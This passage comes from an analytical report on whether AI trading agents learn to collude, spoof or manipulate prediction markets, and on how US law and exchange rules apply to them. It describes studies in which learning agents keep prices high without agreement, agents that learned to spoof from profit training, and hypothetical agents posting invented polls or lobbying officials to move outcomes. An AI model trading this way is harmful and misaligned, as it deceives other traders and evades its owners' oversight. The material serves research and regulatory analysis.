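They replaced the informed traders with two Q-learning programs that could not communicate. Each program knew the current asset's value and remembered only the last round's value and price. It could choose from 15 order sizes, which gave its Q-table 46,500 entries. The programs often ordered at random at first and did so less over time. Each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. The programs earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of conditions, for two reasons.

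### Punishment triggered by prices

If random orders are small, a program can tell from the last price whether the other program traded aggressively. In the example, ordering 450 raises the price by an extra 1.5 cents, which stands out if random orders usually move the price by 0.2 cents but not if they usually move it by 10 cents.

Early in training, large orders earn the most because the opponent is ordering at random. Once both programs order aggressively, their profits fall. Through occasional random trials, they then learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move, while large orders remain best after a big one. Both programs therefore place small orders until a big price move, then trade aggressively for a while, which works as a punishment even though neither program has a concept of punishing.

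In the example, a trader who orders 450 gains $2.25 once. If the other trader responds by ordering 400 for two rounds, that trader earns $16 instead of $18 in each, a loss of about $3.70 when ρ is 0.95. One round of punishment would cost only $1.90, which is too little to outweigh the $2.25 gain.

Collusion based on price triggers also requires many investors who ignore the latest news and trade against any price far from the asset's usual value. Without them, the market maker sets prices mainly by working out what the informed traders know. Those traders then have to trade cautiously even if they aren't colluding, and prices reveal too little for either to notice the other deviating. Dou and colleagues prove that such collusion is impossible if there are too few of these investors or if the random orders are too large.

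### A shared learning bias

When random orders are large, the programs still earn more than the competitive profit, because both wrongly learn that large orders are bad. If random buying raises the price by 20 cents in one round, an order for 450 units does $90 worse than usual, while an order for 300 does $60 worse. The program lowers its estimate for the large order and rarely tries it again, so the mistake stays in its table. A lucky result distorts the estimate only briefly, because the program repeats the action and averaging in the new results soon corrects it.

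Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The programs do not punish each other, and any one of them would earn more by ordering more. A smaller volume of random trading weakens this bias but makes it easier to use price triggers for punishment. Under both mechanisms, prices become less accurate, and additional informed traders reduce the excess profit.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. When the traders do punish each other, this is mostly a dispute over the word "collusion", since other investors lose as they would to a cartel. The objection is stronger when the behavior comes from the learning bias, because the traders are just making the same mistake.

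*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests which case applies by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to deviate for one round, and comparing the other agent's response with its behavior in the original. With substantial random trading, two Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel order sizes, but neither responded when the other deviated, and deviating was profitable. This supports the learning-bias explanation. With little random trading, the other agent did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. The study's basic market leaves out the investors who ignore news, which may explain why it found weaker punishment than Dou and colleagues did.

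### Language models that only have a prompt

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learners. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for competing firms and found that they quickly charged more than the competitive price. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far prices exceeded that level. The models' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model firms selling several products divided the market between them without being told to.

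These models did not learn from rewards during the experiments, so their behavior came from earlier training, the prompt and the record of past rounds. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) is designed to study the prompt's influence. It places Google's Gemma 3 in a simulated silver market with chats based on a lawsuit against banks and changes one aspect of the framing at a time.

High prices are also weak evidence of collusion between language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which human buyers and sellers usually reach the competitive price. None of the three groups of models fully did so, though there was no reason to suspect collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested whether private chat and pressure from a boss lead language-model sellers to collude. But *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that sellers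 in that market gain nothing by undercutting each other, because each has only one item to sell per round. Prices could therefore stay high without cooperation.

Forced deviations are a clearer test of collusion. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, none of the language models trading in Kyle's market punished a deviation unless the prompt told it to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, placed similar orders whether the market had little random trading or a lot, so it looked extremely competitive in the first case and more restrained than a cartel in the second.

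In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut as punishment would require, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models also wrote about them but never retaliated, so a model's stated plan is poor evidence of what it will do. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other messages, they mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened the others or responded to a deviation.

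### Language models trained on profit

The same study then trained small language models with profit as the reward. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B that trained against each other in Kyle's market earned as much as a cartel, but each had only learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt. That was close to the cartel's order, which was about 1.06 times this value, while the competitive order was about 1.41 times. A copy trading alone placed the same orders, and neither copy responded when the other deviated.

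In the pricing game, what the model learned depended on its opponent during training.

| Opponent during training | What the model learned | Result of a 10% price cut against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup near the competitive price | The copy ignores it |
| A program that copies the model's last price | To keep its price high | The copy ignores it, so the cut pays |
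| A program that often undercuts | To match price cuts | The copy matches it, and the cut loses money in 4 of 9 runs |

Pairs of copies of the models in the last two rows could earn the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level. Only the models that matched price cuts could enforce the high price, and they did so unreliably. None had trained to maintain a cartel with its own copies. They had learned to respond to a rival that kept undercutting them, and responding the same way to their copies discouraged those copies from cutting prices.

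Starting a severe price war would have made the undercutting program stop, and would have been more profitable for the model than matching the program's cuts. No language model learned this tactic without help. In each of nine training runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When the researchers forced a price war in one opportunity out of ten, the model learned the tactic in every run. Q-learners, which try every action at random, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though with 30 times as much experience.

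The same limit probably applies to spoofing. Byrd's agent had only six actions and tried them all, while a language model trained to avoid fraud might almost never place a misleading order, leaving little spoofing for training on profit to reinforce. But if the model occasionally places such orders and they make money, training could make them much more common. None of the experiments covered here trained a language model in a market where it could spoof.

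### How far these results apply to real markets

The length of training is a serious objection to the Q-learning results. An agent that trades every 15 minutes would need about 570 years to complete 20 million rounds, and real traders would change their behavior long before then. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them live. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes another reply, that language models can follow instructions in an unfamiliar market without such training. In *Sticky Collusion*, pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents settled into collusive prices after 13 to 23 rounds in three of five markets. Byrd's Q-learner also needed only ten simulated days to learn spoofing, which doesn't require cooperation from a rival.

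Most of the experiments have only two competitors, and collusion becomes much harder with more. In the earlier trading example, defecting from the cartel raises a trader's profit from $18 to $20.25. If ten traders shared the cartel's profit, defecting would raise a trader's profit from $3.60 to $10.89. Tacit collusion is therefore more likely in a thin market with two or three regular traders than in a crowded market on a presidential election.

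Dou and colleagues gave every trader the same algorithm and settings. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that this uniformity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and that real traders increasingly rely on similar models. The point about similar models seems fair, since many people could run trading agents on the same language model. They are less convincing when they argue that no trader would adopt a better algorithm because rivals would upgrade theirs in response and everyone's profits would disappear. A trader could still earn extra money until the rivals caught up, and when collusion comes from the learning bias, no trader is watching for deviations.

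New competitors are another obstacle to collusion. *Sticky Collusion* copied the three collusive markets and replaced one or both firms with new agents that had no memory of earlier rounds. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original firms, in 9 of 30 after one replacement and in 1 of 30 after two. But the new agents opened with prices even higher than a monopolist would charge, so competition did not return. The pilot was small, and it replaced firms rather than adding one that had a reason to undercut the others.

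### What carries over to event contracts

The assets in Dou and colleagues' model expire after one round and pay a definite value, much like the contracts in a daily temperature series. Traders in a single contract have little reason to collude near its end, because nobody can punish them after the last trade. If they expect collusion to fail then, they have less reason to collude just before that, and so on back to the start. This argument is weaker for a series of contracts, because the same traders can meet again in the next one. On Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, the same programs can meet in up to 288 rounds a day.

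Guaranteed settlement also limits collusion. If informed traders keep a contract at $0.50 when it is worth $0.60, an outsider can buy it and hold it until it settles, without waiting for the price to rise. But the outsider needs to know the price is wrong, and nobody knows a future event's probability as precisely as the traders in Kyle's market know the asset's value.

Collusion between market makers is easier to imagine. Suppose a contract is worth $0.50, and two competing makers would bid $0.49 and ask $0.51. If both instead bid $0.46 and ask $0.54, every taker loses 4 cents per contract instead of 1. Each maker can see the other's offers in the order book, so a price cut is much easier to notice than in Kyle's market. Polymarket's small group of regular makers adds to the concern. But any trader can attract the buyers by asking $0.53, and the regular makers would have to narrow their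 spread to win them back.

The learning bias might affect event contracts more than stocks. Even a good purchase of an event contract often loses everything, so an agent that learns from a short record could easily give up on a good strategy after a few losses. If all the informed traders made this mistake, they would trade too timidly and the price would stay further from the true probability. This is an inference from the simulations. In a large market, one well-informed trader with enough money could still correct the price.

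Spoofing requires other traders or programs that react quickly to the order book. Many event markets have few of them, and a slow agent risks having its misleading order filled. If the agent bids $0.38 for 2,000 contracts and bad news arrives before its next cycle, it may have spent $760 on nearly worthless contracts. Spoofing is more plausible in busy markets with market-making programs, but an agent there would need software that reacts faster than a language model. The agents in *Prediction Arena* could not have learned to spoof, because they placed only immediate orders and did not train on their results.

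### Evidence from actual prediction markets

None of these experiments used event contracts, and there seems to be no published test of whether trading agents learn to spoof or collude on a prediction market. The known cases of suspected manipulation on live exchanges do not show whether agents learn these tactics on their own, because a person may have written the strategy even where software probably placed the orders.

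Outsiders would also struggle to detect learned spoofing. Byrd's detector needs each trader's sequence of orders and cancellations, but public market data usually don't show which orders came from the same trader. Polymarket's public record of trades identifies accounts but doesn't include cancelled orders. An exchange could use its account data to look for such sequences, but it would still need the agent's training history to know whether the agent had learned to spoof or been instructed to.

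Collusion is even harder to establish, because market makers may also set wide spreads to protect themselves from better-informed traders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* suggests testing copies of deployed agents in a replica of their market, or comparing how rivals respond to deviations across similar markets.

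## Whether exchange rules and market law restrain automated traders

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures, swaps and event contracts, forbids fraud, price manipulation and spoofing, and makes no exception for trades that a program chose. But most of these bans depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to prove if an agent came up with the conduct without its owner asking for it.

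### What the law forbids

| Law | Conduct | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6(c)(1) of the Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 | Deceiving people in connection with a swap | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a swap's price | Intent to create an artificial price |
| Section 4c(a)(5) | Spoofing on a registered exchange | Intent to cancel the order before anyone fills it |
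| Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute | Restricting competition | An agreement |

Rule 180.1 has the widest reach because recklessness is enough to violate it. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't require traders to disclose everything they know. Trading on private information breaks the rule only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An agent may therefore trade on a public document that everyone else has overlooked. An agent with access to its owner's work email is riskier, because it could trade on the employer's secrets without the owner noticing.

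A separate provision bars federal employees, members of Congress and court staff from trading on non-public information from their jobs or passing it to others for trading, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the star of a 1983 film about a stolen crop report.

Tacit collusion is mostly legal because the firms involved have made no agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful". If two market-making agents each learn to keep their spreads wide, antitrust law gives the traders who accept their prices no obvious remedy. But if the agents send each other messages proposing to act together, a prosecutor could present the messages as an agreement between their owners.

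### What exchanges may list, and the rules of 2026

Exchanges registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This is the US rule that deals most directly with outcome manipulation, because it applies before anyone trades and doesn't depend on intent. A contract that settles on the reading of one unattended thermometer is hard to reconcile with that standard.

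The CFTC has begun to apply this standard to contracts that one person can decide. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the agency warned exchanges about contracts on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. These contracts carry a higher risk of manipulation, which the exchange must address before listing them. About two weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections, Kalshi stopped offering contracts on President Trump's statements. Head Topics' *Kalshi Bans Trump Statement Bets After CFTC Enforcement Action* reports that the CFTC had ordered a temporary pause. Kalshi still offered a market on a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who could likewise decide the outcome himself.

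The CFTC also finished or proposed several general rules late in the year. On 4 December it approved a final rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. A 2024 proposal would have banned all such contracts. Under the final rule, the agency first asks whether a contract's settlement depends on one of those activities, then whether the contract is against the public interest, as Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so no earlier than February 2027.

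A proposal issued the day before would restrict misleading marketing and close gaps in money-laundering checks where customers trade without a broker. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports a 60-day comment period, so the proposal is not yet binding. Another final rule, on data reporting, comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*. The rule starts to take effect on 29 January 2027, but some requirements apply only later that year.

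None of these measures appears to target automated traders. The CFTC proposed rules for them in 2015 that would have made some firms register and keep their source code available for inspection. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead required exchanges to guard against disruptions from electronic trading.

### Enforcement cases

National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* reports that the CFTC had brought four cases over trading on prediction markets by October 2026. Two are still in court. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, allegedly used classified information about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) reports that he bought about $33,934 of contracts on Polymarket, and the CFTC's complaint (2026) alleges that he made more than $404,000. The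 legal news site Mondaq reports that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, allegedly made about $1.2 million on at least 23 contracts by using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches.

The other two cases, against Gabriel Perez and George Santos, ended in settlements. Kalshi has also punished traders itself. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* describes Kalshi's cases against a political candidate who bet on his own candidacy and an editor for a YouTube channel who bet on the content of upcoming videos.

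We can use these settlements to estimate how far the money alone would deter someone. If c is the chance of detection, the average gain from a scheme is

(1 − c) × profit − c × penalty

where the penalty is whatever the trader pays in addition to giving up the profit. The last column shows the value of c at which the scheme breaks even.

| Case | Who imposed the penalty | Profit given up | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
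|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | CFTC | $107,539 | $65,000 | 62% |
| Santos | CFTC | $17,570 | $17,500 | 50% |
| YouTube editor | Kalshi | $5,398 | $15,000 | 26% |
| Political candidate | Kalshi | $246 | $2,000 | 11% |

The CFTC's penalties look small by this measure, though the agency reduced Perez's because he cooperated. Kalshi later fined Santos another $71,356 and banned him for life, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The fine lowers his break-even chance to below 20%. The calculation also leaves out trading bans, lost jobs and the risk of prison, which matter a great deal to a White House employee but may matter less to an anonymous owner who can start another agent under a new account.

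The Santos case also leaves a gap in the law on outcome manipulation. According to National Law Review, the CFTC accused him of manipulation because he made misleading statements, but didn't accuse him of insider trading because the information about his plans was his own. If he had quietly bought NO contracts and stayed at home, the government would have had a much harder case to make. But the CFTC may claim wider authority. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), a CFTC advisory described the candidate's trades on his own candidacy as a potential violation of the same anti-fraud rule.

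### How far US law reaches Polymarket's offshore exchange

The listing standard and the duty to monitor trading apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC, which include Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange but not Polymarket's offshore one. In 2022, Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty for offering unregistered contracts to Americans. The offshore exchange was supposed to block US users after that, but Van Dyke allegedly accessed it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

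US law can still reach individual traders on the offshore exchange. The Act's rules on swaps apply abroad if the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce. Spagnuolo argues that his trades took place outside the United States. The government has replied that Google is an American company, and says it can show that some of his counterparties were in the country. If a court accepts that argument, the same reasoning would apply to many trades on the exchange. US law would probably still not reach a foreign owner whose agent manipulates a contract on Paris temperatures and takes money only from other foreigners.

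The spoofing ban covers only conduct on registered exchanges. To punish spoofing on the offshore exchange, the CFTC would have to treat it as fraud under Rule 180.1.

Even on US exchanges, the CFTC's authority is less secure than its cases suggest. An event contract is a swap only if the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) quotes the agency's enforcement director calling it a "myth" that insider trading is allowed on prediction markets. But DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged* reports that Van Dyke's lawyers argue his contracts were simply wagers on a geopolitical event, and that Rule 180.1 goes further than Congress authorised. Maduro's removal plainly had economic consequences, so this is the CFTC's easiest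 case. It is much less obvious that Santos's attendance at a speech could have any.

According to Lowenstein Sandler's *FinTech Five* (2026), the attorneys general of 43 states argue that sports bets are not swaps and that the CFTC lacks a quorum because it has only one commissioner. Sports bets make up most of Kalshi's trading, so the CFTC could lose much of its power to police the exchange if the states win.

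### Proving intent when the agent found the method

Suppose an agent posts a large bid, sells the contracts it holds when other traders raise their bids, and then cancels its own bid. This is spoofing if the agent meant to cancel all along, but ordinary trading if it canceled because a new weather forecast changed its estimate. The exchange's records look the same in both cases. Hundreds of repetitions would rule out coincidence, but they wouldn't show what the owner wanted.

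Prosecutors have won convictions against people who spoofed with software, but in those cases they could show what a human had asked for. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose program placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the orders to act as decoys. Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof without such instructions. The owner of an agent like that could truthfully deny having planned the spoofing, and under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness isn't enough for a spoofing violation.

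If an agent's written reasoning says that it will post a bid to mislead other traders, and it then does so, investigators have a clear record. But the intent that matters legally is that of people and companies, so the record helps prove intent mainly if the agent's owner read it and let the agent continue. Models' stated plans are also unreliable, as the pricing experiments showed.

Rule 180.1 is the more promising route. A court could well find an owner reckless for giving an agent a social-media account, telling it only to maximise profit, and ignoring a log full of invented polls. An owner who forbade false statements and checked the log every day would have a good defence even if the agent still made one. Most owners will fall somewhere between these two, and none of the CFTC's four cases, as lawyers describe them, depended on conduct that software devised.

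### Who could be liable

The user who holds the account is the obvious person to pursue. The Act treats the acts of an "agent, or other person" working for someone as that person's own. Courts apply this to human employees, but whether it covers software is an open question. If the software is only a tool, the orders are the user's own, but the government still has to prove the user's intent. That is easier with the agents offered by the investing app Public, because customers approve fixed rules, which leaves a record of what they agreed to.

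A developer who wilfully helps someone else break the Commodity Exchange Act is also liable. In 2018, prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for a trader who spoofed. The criminal case ended without a conviction, although the company later settled with the CFTC. A developer who sells a general trading agent is less directly involved in any spoofing than Thakkar was, but one who saw the agent learn to spoof in simulation and sold it anyway would have a much weaker defence. No court seems to have ruled on whether a developer is liable when training an agent to make a profit led it to spoof.

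Brokers registered with the CFTC must supervise how their staff and agents handle customers' accounts. It is unclear how far that duty extends to a customer's AI agent.

The CFTC can act against an exchange that lists easily manipulated contracts or fails to monitor trading. Traders who lost money can sue the exchange for not enforcing its rules, but they must prove bad faith, so an honest failure to spot an agent's manipulation would not be enough.

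### What exchanges do themselves

Kalshi can punish conduct that federal law doesn't cover, and it doesn't have to prove deception. According to Legal 500, the exchange's rules forbid trading by anyone who can get non-public information about the event or who can influence its outcome, directly or indirectly.

This rule works well for a candidate or a teleprompter operator but is hard to apply to an agent, because almost any agent with an email account could have some indirect influence on a public office's decision. Kalshi would have to exclude nearly everyone who can write a letter if it counted that kind of influence, but a narrower reading would miss an agent that buys contracts first and then finds someone to persuade.

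The Act also requires registered exchanges to set position limits, or less rigid "accountability" levels, where necessary. An owner can split a position across accounts, so these limits work only to the extent that the exchange can tell who controls each account.

Kalshi checks the identity of customers who join directly, but many traders come through a broker, which checks them instead. CFTC chairman Michael Selig said that these traders aren't always flagged before they bet and that the agency was considering rules to close the gap, according to Asianet Newsable's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Talks About Catching Political Figures*. Customers of the broker Public reach Kalshi this way, so the gap affects Public's trading agent, one of the first sold to ordinary investors.

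Neither exchange tries to keep agents out. The table compares the main measures that exchanges use or could adopt.

| Measure | Price manipulation | Outcome manipulation | Tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Cap the gain per account | Cap the gain per account | Little effect |
| Identity checks | Connect accounts that push a price together | Connect a winner to the event, if there is a connection | Show whether apparent rivals have one owner |
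| Monitoring of orders and trades | Reveals sudden pushes and repeated cancellations | Reveals unusual bets, but not emails or bribes | Reveals wide spreads, but not their cause |
| Ban on traders with influence over the event | Little effect | Deters known insiders | No effect |
| Taker fees and short delays | Make it dearer to push a price and sell | Little effect | Little effect |
| Several resolution sources and longer reviews | Little effect | Make influence harder and easier to reverse | No effect |

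Fees affect the first two behaviours differently. In the earlier example of a trader who bought 1,000 contracts and sold them back, fees made up about a third of the loss. A trader who buys 7,500 contracts at $0.20 and then causes the event pays a fee of $84 on a profit of $6,000. Delaying takers' orders by a few seconds gives makers time to cancel old offers, but it would barely affect an agent that trades every 15 minutes.

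Better settlement rules are the most effective protection against outcome manipulation, and exchanges have tended to change them only after a dispute. Polymarket's change of sensor in Paris and Kalshi's rule on deaths both followed disputes. Polymarket has so far kept its token vote despite the dispute over the minerals deal.

### The case that existing rules are enough

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing (Stephanie, 2026). His exchange's record offers some support for this. Kalshi flagged Santos's trades and referred them to regulators almost six months before he settled (Fortune, 2026). In a comment letter to the CFTC, PTG (2026) favors contracts that resist manipulation, and surveillance designed for event contracts, over broad bans.

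On this view, an agent needs no special law because a person or company opened the account, supplied the money and keeps the profit. That owner has a strong reason to supervise the agent if the exchange can confiscate the winnings. Agents may even be easier to investigate than human traders, whose reasons are usually private, because an agent may leave its instructions, notes, searches and messages in a log. An investigator who obtained the log could see whether the agent had emailed an official after buying the contracts.

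### The case that they are not

This argument depends on finding the owner. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective identified 152 Polymarket accounts that it suspects of trading on US military secrets, with combined winnings of $8 million. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that such accounts were typically new, made a large bet on a long shot, then cashed out and disappeared. They won 97.2% of the time on average, but this is weaker evidence if the researchers chose accounts partly because their long shots had paid off. The trades were public, and outsiders noticed them without learning who had made them. An owner could spread an agent's trades over many accounts like these.

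We can also infer little about agents from the CFTC's successes. All four defendants had a clear connection to the event, as a soldier, an employee, a speechwriter's colleague or the person whose attendance was in question. Investigators who notice a suspicious bet can look for such a connection, but the trading records would not show one if a stranger's agent had sent an official a persuasive email.

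Sending a truthful email may not be an offence either, because the anti-fraud rule requires deception and Kalshi's rule on influence is hard to apply to an outsider. Tacit collusion may also break no rule, and better surveillance can't make lawful pricing a violation.

Existing law is therefore a serious threat to an identifiable owner who tells an agent to spoof or spread false news, but a fairly weak one to an owner who asks only for profit and doesn't look at how the agent earns it. Exchanges could narrow that gap without waiting for Congress or the courts by making account holders responsible for whatever their agents do, regardless of intent, and requiring them to keep the agents' logs. That would help on exchanges that verify their customers' identities, but would do little about an anonymous account on Polymarket's offshore exchange.
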